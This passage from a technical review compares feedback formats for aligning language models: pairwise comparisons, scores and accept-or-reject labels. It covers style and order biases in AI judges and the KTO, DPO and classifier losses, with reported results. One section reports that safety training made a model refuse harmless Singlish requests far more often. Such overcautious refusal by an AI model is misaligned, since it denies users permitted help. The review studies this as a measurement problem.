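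Comparing items was faster than scoring them in all seven tasks, but it required fewer answers and did not save time on each one. For ten taglines, workers made five choices at about 50 seconds each or gave ten scores at about 34 seconds each. In the other tasks, the time per answer differed by about a fifth at most.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found no significant time saving in a test with eight people. Each judgement took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the captions. But the participants agreed with each other more when they compared captions than when they rated them.

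### Why sorted scores are not the same as comparisons

Shah and colleagues concluded that people don't compare two items by scoring each and checking which score is higher. For example, a person can see which of two circles is bigger without estimating the area of either. Asking people for comparisons may therefore be more useful than asking for scores, even though scores can be sorted into a ranking.

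Ranking items by their scores also combines the errors in both scores. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the error in the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, about 1.41 times as large. A worker may also become stricter between the first item and the tenth, or give both the same round number. Pairs made from ratings, as in UltraFeedback, can therefore contain errors that direct comparisons would have avoided.

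### When lower noise outweighs coarser answers

Even an accurate comparison carries at most one bit, so lower noise alone doesn't make comparisons the better choice. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem that weighs this limit against the lower noise. It assumes that people make $n$ judgements, spread evenly over $d$ items, and that the items' true qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. A score is an item's quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ to the difference in quality between two items, and shows only which item then comes out ahead. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

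For large $n$, the best possible method has a worst-case average squared error per item of

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\quad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both errors grow with $d$ and shrink with $n$ in the same way, so the better format doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements. It depends on the noise in each format and on how widely the qualities vary. Shah and colleagues advise developers to measure the noise in a small pilot, using questions with known answers.

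The theorem's bounds are too far apart to show how noisy comparisons can be and still give less error than scores. If $B = \sigma_o$, the theorem guarantees less error from comparisons only when a score is about 100 times as noisy as a comparison. When the items are close in quality, a direct calculation under the same model puts the error from comparisons at about $0.79\,d\sigma_o^2/n$, which is less than the error from scores if $\sigma_o$ is below about $1.13\,\sigma_c$. Someone who compares two items by silently scoring both has $\sigma_o = 1.41\,\sigma_c$ and would do better to report the scores. When qualities differ widely, comparisons need a lower $\sigma_o$ relative to $\sigma_c$, because the better item wins nearly every time and the results reveal little about the size of the gap.

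For three tasks, Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each group to estimate the true values, and repeated this 100 times. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Task | Tau, comparing | Tau, scoring | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
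| Spelling mistakes | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Piano notes | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| City distances | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Comparisons gave a better order than scoring each time, but they were no better at recovering the number of spelling mistakes. The city result needs caution because the 2015 paper repeats a tau of 0.09 for scoring, which fits the earlier error rate of 46%. In the revised figures, scoring puts only 20% of pairs in the wrong order, so tau should be near 0.6.

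All these experiments tested comparisons against numerical scores, often on scales with many values. People giving accept-or-reject labels don't have to choose between 60 and 70, but they may still apply different standards for acceptance or change their standards as they work. The experiments therefore support an advantage of comparisons over accept-or-reject labels only by analogy.

### The closest test of yes-or-no labels

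No published study seems to have randomly assigned some people to accept or reject language-model answers and others to compare the same answers. The closest evidence comes from a small check in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a paper on training open models to follow instructions. Two annotators judged each of 119 examples, which paired answers from ChatGPT and two sizes of an early Tülu model. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable and 72% of the time on which answer was better, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

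These figures favor yes-or-no labels, but chance agreement is also more common with two options, especially if annotators accept most answers. Two people who each accept 70% of answers at random agree 58% of the time, and at 90% they agree 82% of the time. For comparisons, random verdicts would score 52% if 20% were ties and the rest split evenly. The annotators' 72% on comparisons is then 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Their 84% on acceptability would be 62% of the way if they accepted 70% of answers, but only 11% of the way if they accepted 90%, so which format is more reliable depends on how many answers people accept.

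The same annotators made both judgements, so each may have influenced the other. High agreement also doesn't make a label more useful for training, since binary labels don't show which of two accepted answers is better.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* reports a larger test on language-model answers, using ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers pooled three workers' judgements per item and turned the ratings into orderings. They also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats.

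The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons for people and 58% for the AI annotator. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Most of these mismatches involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other, rather than opposite winners.

| Outcome | People | AI annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
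| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties are common in the ratings because most answers received similar scores. About 80% scored above 4, and the AI annotator gave mostly 5s and 6s. If two answers both get a 6, any preference between them counts as a mismatch. When neither format produced a tie, the two gave opposite results 34% of the time for people and 38% for the AI annotator, compared with 50% expected by chance.

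Much of the mismatch between people's ratings and comparisons may have little to do with format. One person's comparisons agreed with the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, and ratings agreed with comparisons 63.1% of the time. Both figures count half a point when only one side called a tie. Changing the format therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. However, the pooled verdicts should be steadier than one person's, so format may still have some effect.

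The AI results are better evidence of such an effect because one model gave both kinds of judgement, but the order of the responses added another source of noise. The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs. Many of its "ties" are therefore cases where the order decided the winner. In a smaller test, GPT-4, a stronger model, still gave different results in the two formats for 50% of the pairs.

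Seeing the rival answer seems to affect annotators' labels more than the rating scale does. When annotators rated two answers side by side from 1 to 7, they ordered them differently than separate ratings did in 58% of 500 cases. The mismatched pairs were closer in quality on average, and some annotators said they had given weight to different qualities in the two formats. One answer won a comparison because it was dense with detail, but the people rating it alone marked it down for that.

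The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better. The researchers trained one preference model on the AI annotator's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each then picked the best of 64 answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. People judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over Alpaca-7B without a preference model.

| Evaluation by people | Gain from ratings | Gain from comparisons |
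|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating single answers | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each format favored the model trained on it, whether people or the AI annotator did the judging. Comparisons favored their model by 5.9 points, while ratings favored theirs by only 0.7, which is too small to count as a real difference with 553 test prompts. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much improvement users would notice, because users usually see one answer at a time.

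### Differences that crowdworkers could not see

Comparisons can fail to reveal a real difference. In their 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. From about 6,000 choices they computed Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The scores rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion.

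Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the workers' tiny preference between them on limited training and an incentive to finish quickly. Another explanation may be that the larger model's extra ability rarely showed in ordinary conversation. In either case, more comparisons from the same workers would mainly have measured that preference more precisely. Accept-or-reject labels would probably not have helped, since workers who can't see which answer is better have little reason to accept one and reject the other.

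### How style and order sway AI judges

Developers now often replace human annotators with AI judges, which can give millions of labels cheaply but have biases of their own. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style affects judges more when they compare two responses than when they score one. It used four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

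Each judge first assessed pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. The researchers then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten answer beat the original winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two, and in 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect.

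One reason is that comparing two answers makes judges notice small differences. In another test, judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. When judges scored each answer separately, the two scores were identical for 85 to 93% of the pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to favor the answer with the added style.

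A scale that gives most answers the same score would be largely unaffected by style even if it measured nothing, so stability alone isn't evidence of accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three instructions. Judges usually identified the correct answer, whether they compared the two or scored each separately. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, the two largest judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but their scores remained accurate. This is stronger evidence for single scores than the MT-Bench result, where the rewriting might have improved some answers. However, the tests covered only three styles and did not include any of the leading closed models as judges.

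In the blue sky example, B and C have qualities of 1 and 0.8, so a confident tone that adds 0.3 to a judge's impression of C would reverse the comparison. Both answers would still get a "yes" if the judge accepted or rejected each one separately, because they are well above the bar of zero. But the same tone could turn a "no" into a "yes" for an answer just below zero. This suggests that the format more vulnerable to style depends on whether close pairs or borderline answers are more common.

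The order of two answers in a full ranking can also depend on which other answers are ranked with them, although the Plackett-Luce model assumes it does not. When Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, replacing one of them reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17% of cases. In pairwise comparisons, 8 to 11% of cases were inconsistent because A beat B and B beat C, but A did not beat C.

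The order in which the answers are presented also affects AI judges' verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of comparisons for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Judging every pair in both orders reveals these cases but requires twice as many judgments.

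Some order effects remain even when judges score one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each, AI judges tend to favor scores at certain positions in the list. For most models, averaging the results from a few random orders of the list reduced the resulting error.

### Agreement between AI judges

A study of about 350,000 judgements seems to point the other way. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how far a benchmark's results depend on the choice of AI judge. Write $\sigma_s^2$ for the variance due to real differences between the systems under test, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ for the variance due to particular judges favoring particular systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of test questions, the reliability of the results approaches

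$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

More questions can't raise this limit, because a judge's taste for one system affects every question.

When six current models scored single answers from 0 to 5, the limit was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions. Adding three more judges, including a deliberately weak one, lowered it to between 0.60 and 0.79. With comparisons, the limit was 0.986, so a single judge was enough. The comparison test covered only 11 systems, against 42 or more for scoring, but the lower end of its margin of error was still 0.934.

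This result is compatible with the one from Tripathi and colleagues because Anand measured whether judges agree, not whether they are right. If every judge likes a confident tone, they can agree almost perfectly on the wrong winner when comparing answers. Anand also found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was about 7 points, so a developer who always shows the new model first could mistake this order effect for progress.

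The reliability of single scores also depends on the scoring prompt. On the same MT-Bench questions, replacing a generic 0-to-5 rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Some of the weakness of single scores therefore comes from poor instructions, which are easy to improve.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found another reason comparisons can look better than they are. AI judges matched human reviewers' scores of academic papers more closely when they compared papers than when they rated them one at a time, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the scores. The ratings had ordered the papers equally well but placed them at the wrong points on the scale. This kind of error doesn't affect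 a ranking, but it would distort accept-or-reject labels, because the judge would accept too many or too few papers until someone adjusted the threshold.

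## Training a model directly on accept-or-reject labels

Accept-or-reject labels are usually easier to collect than comparisons, especially in deployed products, so Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to learn from them. They expected one label to teach a model less than one comparison, and hoped that having more labels would make up for this. In their tests, KTO matched or beat DPO even when both were trained on the same answers. This is the main experimental argument that comparisons are unnecessary, but its strength depends on where the labels came from.

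### The KTO loss step by step

KTO uses ideas from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more heavily than gains.

In KTO, the "outcome" is the implied reward, $r = \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, which measures how much more likely an answer has become during training. It is DPO's score without the factor $\beta$. The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of the answers the model would now write, so it measures how far the model as a whole has drifted. Because writing new answers at every step would be slow, KTO estimates $z_0$ by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched examples. If the average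 is negative, KTO uses zero.

A logistic curve, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, then turns the distance from the reference point into a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for an accepted answer} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

The loss for an answer is its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, minus its value.

Suppose a user accepts answer A about the blue sky. The reference model gives A a log probability of −60 and the model being trained gives it −50, so $r$ is 10. If $z_0$ is 4, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1, the value is $\sigma(0.6) = 0.65$ and the loss is 0.35. If the user had rejected A, the loss would be 0.65, and training would make A less likely.

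If the model raises the implied reward of every answer by 10, including the mismatched ones, both $r$ and $z_0$ rise by 10 and the loss stays at 0.35. The model can lower the loss only by making accepted answers more likely relative to its overall shift, which $z_0$ measures. DPO instead uses the rejected answer to the same prompt as the reference point.

The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so answers far from the reference point have little effect on training in KTO. The table shows how strongly each method trains on an example, leaving out the common factor $\beta$. The score is $\beta(r - z_0)$ for an accepted answer in KTO, and the scaled difference in reward between the preferred answer and the other one in DPO.

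| Score | Strength of KTO update | Strength of DPO update |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (model badly wrong) | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 5 (model clearly right) | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The separate weights help when one kind of label is rare. With 1,000 accepted answers and 10,000 rejected ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set the weight on rejected answers, $\lambda_U$, to 1 and the weight on accepted answers, $\lambda_D$, to between 10 and 15. This gives the accepted answers up to 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected ones, reversing the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They suggest giving rejections more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic answers.

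### The 2024 tests against DPO

For the main tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public datasets of comparisons. DPO used the pairs, while KTO used the same answers one at a time, with each winner labelled accepted and each loser labelled rejected. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers against answers from the datasets.

After a round of imitation learning, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without that round, KTO was better on the three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. The two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models, an older and weaker family.

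The largest gap came from a different experiment, in which the researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a strong model.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
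|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both answers to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with a DPO-style curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and by 10 points when KTO was trained on only one answer per prompt, which halved its data. These gaps are still informative, although the scores behind them are outdated. In the revised paper, Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 76.4 on GSM8K after KTO training.

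KTO's lead on this dataset came mainly from the shape of its loss, not the format of its labels. The run with a DPO-style curve kept KTO's single labelled answers but replaced $1 - \sigma$ in the loss with $-\log \sigma$, as in DPO, so training no longer ignored accepted answers that were very unlikely under the model. Its results were within 2.5 points of DPO's on all four benchmarks. This small gap also suggests that splitting the pairs did little harm.

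Another experiment tested whether KTO relied on having both answers from each pair. It discarded 90% of the accepted answers for Llama 7B, leaving one for every ten rejected answers, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. KTO still outperformed DPO, but DPO was a weak baseline here because it had given virtually no improvement over imitation at 7 billion parameters and below.

They also used KTO and DPO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations in which the answers to a prompt do not depend on one another. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 65% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO. When KTO was given only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, its result was 63%, and its lead over DPO was within the margin of error. The difference between the models trained on all the data was larger with human judges, who preferred KTO's answers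 to the dataset's in 73% of 214 cases and DPO's in 62%.

### Noisy and contradictory labels

If an accepted answer looks extremely unlikely to the model, the label may be wrong. DPO trains hardest on such examples, while KTO barely trains on them. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this explains much of KTO's success, since public preference data come from many people who make mistakes and disagree. The run with the DPO-style curve is consistent with this explanation, since it removed the protection against extreme examples and lost most of the gain.

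This protection also keeps KTO from learning correct answers that are still unlikely under the model. Lowering $\beta$ helps because it shrinks every score, so fewer examples fall on the flat parts of the curve. More passes through the data also help.

Contradictions cause a different problem for DPO. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a share $p$ of people prefer $y_a$. DPO's loss is lowest when

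$$\frac{\pi(y_a|x)}{\pi(y_b|x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b|x)}$$

If a 60% majority prefers $y_a$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of $y_a$ by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model made $y_b$ 1,000 times as likely as $y_a$, the trained model still makes $y_b$ about 17 times as likely. Such ratios are common for long answers, because small differences between token probabilities multiply. KTO with equal weights instead keeps shifting the odds towards $y_a$, although its updates become tiny at the ends of the curve.

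DPO also moves the model towards the majority's choice here, but it stops at a fixed distance from the reference model. The two methods therefore differ here in how far they move the model, and a lower $\beta$ would let DPO move it further. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO has the drawback of settling disagreements in favor of the majority, even a narrow one. They recommend KTO for binary or noisy data and expect DPO to do better on comparisons with few errors and contradictions.

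### Why a classifier can replace DPO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, gave a simpler explanation of why labels on single answers can work. They treat the language model as a classifier that predicts whether a person will accept an answer. Write $r_+$ for the score of an accepted answer and $r_-$ for the score of a rejected one, where the score is the implied reward multiplied by $\beta$. The usual classifier loss for the two answers is

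$$\log(1+e^{-r_+}) + \log(1+e^{r_-}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_- - r_+} + e^{-r_+} + e^{r_-}\right)$$

The DPO loss is $\log(1 + e^{\,r_- - r_+})$, the same expression without the last two terms. Both terms are positive, so the classifier loss is always larger, and pushing it towards zero also pushes the DPO loss towards zero. The left-hand side is a sum with one term for each answer, so the two answers don't have to appear together in training.

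However, the classifier loss can be far above the DPO loss it bounds. If $r_+$ is 2 and $r_-$ is 1, the DPO loss is 0.31 but the classifier loss is 1.44. DPO only trains the model to score the accepted answer above the rejected one, while the classifier loss also pushes the rejected answer's score below zero. Zero has no special meaning for these scores, because training can make both answers more likely than they were before.

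Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from every score. The constant is halfway between the average scores of accepted and rejected answers. In this example it is 1.5, which moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 and lowers the classifier loss to 0.95. The DPO loss doesn't change because the constant cancels. This "reward shift" does a similar job to KTO's reference point, but it uses the labelled answers instead of mismatched ones.

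The comparison used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and UltraFeedback, with models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. On the Anthropic data, KTO improved on imitation about half as much as DPO did. The plain classifier also did worse than DPO, but roughly matched it with the reward shift.

KTO's poor result may have been partly due to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Jung and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for every method, and a shared rate can favor whichever method it suits better. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, and recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for a model with 8 billion parameters. However, most of their own comparisons used DPO's default rate for both methods, and KTO still did well.

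### When accepted and rejected answers come from different prompts

The proof for the classifier assumes that accepted and rejected answers come from the same prompts. Feedback from real users breaks this assumption. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs up will be for writing and most of its thumbs down for code. The classifier can then reduce its loss by making code of every kind less likely, without learning how good code differs from bad. A comparison avoids this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

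Jung and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting each rejected answer by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the frequencies of the prompt among accepted and rejected answers. Suppose that writing makes up 80% of the accepted answers and 20% of the rejected ones, and code makes up the rest. Rejected writing gets a weight of 4 and rejected code a weight of 0.25, so 80% of the total weight in both groups now goes to writing. In practice, a small model estimates the weight by guessing from the text of a prompt which group it came from.

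To test the correction, the researchers took most of the accepted answers from conversations that users had shared and most of the rejected answers from a collection of academic language tasks. When only a quarter of the data had both accepted and rejected answers to the same prompt, KTO and the uncorrected classifier made the model worse at the academic tasks than it had been after imitation. The corrected classifier still improved the model.

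A more realistic test used answers from a single chatbot in UltraFeedback. An answer with the top helpfulness score counted as a thumbs up and any other as a thumbs down. The 1.6-billion-parameter model then won the following share of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With prompt correction | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

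KTO did not improve the same model when it was trained on answers from two other chatbots. The labels in this experiment are closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback than most, because they depend on an answer's own score rather than on whether it scored higher than another answer. But the experiment had no DPO run, so it can't show what the model would have learned from comparisons.

The correction may also discard useful information. In the example, rejected code gets the least weight, although code is where the chatbot most needs to improve. Jung and colleagues tried the reverse, giving more weight to accepted answers on prompts where users rejected most answers. Their method performed best on one chatbot's data but worse than no correction on another's.

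### Labels made from comparisons

The main tests of KTO against DPO used labels derived from comparisons rather than from people accepting or rejecting individual answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the winner of each comparison "desirable" and the loser "undesirable", which they call "a naive assumption". These labels contain different information from real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

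The blue sky ranking A, B, C, D shows the difference. Its six pairs split into twelve labels:

| Answer | Labels from split pairs | Label from someone judging it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 accepted | Accepted |
| B | 2 accepted, 1 rejected | Accepted |
| C | 1 accepted, 2 rejected | Accepted |
| D | 3 rejected | Rejected |

The share of "accepted" labels falls from 100% for A to 67%, 33% and 0% for the next three, so the split labels preserve the whole ranking, unlike the labels in the last column.

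When accept-or-reject labels come from one ranked pair per prompt, "accepted" only means better than the other answer to that prompt. The standard for acceptance is therefore higher on prompts where both answers are good and lower where both are bad. Exactly half of the labels are positive, whereas real users might accept nearly every answer.

In the tests with one answer per prompt, and in the run without 90% of the accepted answers, each remaining label still recorded the result of a comparison with another answer, even if that answer was left out of KTO's training data. These tests show that KTO can train without pairs, but not that annotators can stop comparing answers.

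Some evidence suggests that even KTO works better when its labels come from comparing answers to the same prompt. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) had a preference model score eight answers to each prompt, paired the best with the worst, and then split each pair into one good and one bad example. They chose this over labelling every answer above one threshold as good and every answer below another as bad, partly for a fair comparison with DPO, but also report that it worked better in practice. They give no figures, but two of the three had helped to create KTO and had no obvious reason to favor comparisons. Pairing probably worked better because fixed thresholds give every answer to an easy prompt the same label, while the best and worst answers always get different ones.

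### Starting from right-or-wrong labels

In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) did the reverse, building pairs for DPO from mathematics solutions already labelled correct or incorrect. They matched each correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem and left out the remaining incorrect solutions. Because the pairs came from absolute judgements, they gave DPO no comparative information that KTO lacked.

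They also tried three learning rates for each method, from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and reported the best result for each. DPO did best at the lowest rate. KTO did too on a Qwen model, but on a DeepSeek model its best rate was 100 times as high. No fixed ratio between their learning rates would therefore have been fair to both methods.

| Training | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
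|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 68.4 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| KTO on the same solutions | 76.7 | 62.5 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| KTO on all solutions | 76.0 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| PIPA-M on the same solutions | 79.1 | 73.8 | 50.8 | 51.6 |

On GSM8K, KTO scored 8 points higher than DPO with one model and 5 points lower with the other. On MATH, a harder set of problems, they were about equal. Adding the leftover incorrect solutions to KTO's training data changed its scores by at most 2 points, so the extra data that single labels make usable had little effect here.

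PIPA-M, the researchers' own method, uses the same labels as KTO with a different loss. It adds a second output to the model that estimates the chance that a solution is correct, then uses Bayes' theorem to combine this estimate with the language model's probabilities and predict each label. On GSM8K with the Qwen model, it beat KTO by 11 points. Changing the loss while keeping the same labels made a larger difference than switching from DPO's pairs to KTO's single answers. IPO, a pairwise variant of DPO, also beat DPO by 5 points with the same model and pairs.

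Comparing DPO with KTO changes both the feedback format and the loss, so either could explain a difference in results. The mathematics results and the Zephyr run with the DPO-style curve both suggest that the loss often has the larger influence.

### Training on the model's own new answers

In the experiments above, the answers were fixed before training began. Developers can also train online, as in RLHF, on answers the model writes as it learns. *Humanline* compared KTO and DPO in both settings, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. Liu and colleagues also tested their modified "humanline" versions, which update the reference model during training and limit how much any single token can affect the loss. The figures are length-corrected win rates against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline on AlpacaEval 2.

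| Training | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | 17.4% | 18.1% |
| Online | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Fixed answers, humanline version | 22.2% | 24.8% |
| Online, humanline version | 22.8% | 26.8% |

DPO scored higher than KTO each time, and in two further runs on answers from another model. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the gaps could individually be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a small advantage for DPO. Moving from fixed to online answers added 5 to 7 points, more than the gap between DPO and KTO in any row. Because the KTO labels again came from split pairs, these results compare two losses, not two kinds of judgement.

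*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 66% of cases on one dataset and 62% on another. Each training example needs about half as much computation as a pair, because it contains one answer instead of two.

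### Data that has no natural pair

Some useful examples have no second answer to compare against. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to refuse toxic requests in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, without refusing harmless ones. Each unsafe prompt had a refusal as the good answer and the model's original unsafe reply as the bad one, but each safe prompt had only a good answer. KTO could train on both sets of prompts, whereas DPO could train only on the unsafe ones.

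| Training after imitation | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO on pairs | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| KTO on the same pairs, split | 30.6% | 8.4% |
| KTO on pairs and safe prompts | 1.0% | 8.7% |

Training with KTO led to more refusals of harmless requests than training with DPO on the same data. That data contained only prompts where refusing was right, and both methods produced models that refused too often. Adding safe prompts to KTO's training data fixed this, so KTO's benefit came from the additional data rather than a better loss. A developer could probably get the same result with DPO by pairing each good answer to a safe prompt with an unnecessary refusal, but would have to produce those refusals.

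Personalisation is a harder case, because a person's past writing shows what they like but contains no rejected answers. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, treated the user's own texts as accepted and other people's texts as rejected. They tested this on five writing tasks, including reviews and headlines, and measured how many words the model's text shared with what the user wrote. On all five tasks, KTO and the classifier from Jung and colleagues did worse than simply imitating the user. They also did worse than a method based on DPO.

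Other people's reviews are mostly good reviews, so training against them also suppresses qualities that the user shares with everyone else. Ma and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a share $\alpha$ of the "rejected" texts would in fact have suited the user. Let $L_{\text{others}}$ be the average loss from treating other people's texts as rejected, and $L_{\text{own}}$ the average loss from treating the user's own texts that way. The loss on the texts that really don't suit the user is then

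$$L_{\text{bad}} = \frac{L_{\text{others}} - \alpha L_{\text{own}}}{1-\alpha}$$

The method trains on this corrected loss, or on zero if it is negative, together with the usual loss for the user's own texts. The scores for review writing show the effect:

| Method | Word overlap, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| KTO | 0.298 |
| Jung and colleagues' classifier | 0.315 |
| Imitation of the user | 0.319 |
| DPO-based method | 0.335 |
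| Corrected method | 0.353 |

The DPO-based method used rejected texts that a model had written for the same prompts, so its lead over KTO may be due as much to better examples of rejected text as to the use of pairs. Also, no user had actually rejected the texts that KTO trained on as rejected. But the failure is the same one Jung and colleagues found with mismatched prompts. A model trained on single labels can learn the wrong difference when accepted and rejected texts differ in more than quality. The corrected method helped most when the other people's writing was least like the user's.

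## Reward models trained on comparisons, ratings and full rankings

Preference models allow a cleaner test of feedback formats than comparing KTO with DPO, which differ in their losses as well as their labels. Researchers can collect several kinds of judgement on the same answers, train one model on each kind, and see which model best predicts new judgements.

### Ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

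In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) built a dataset with both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators read two answers to a prompt and rated each on a five-level scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness and four other qualities. Then they chose the answer they preferred and marked it as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. In the team's early experiments, comparisons calculated by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's trained noticeably weaker models than comparisons collected directly.

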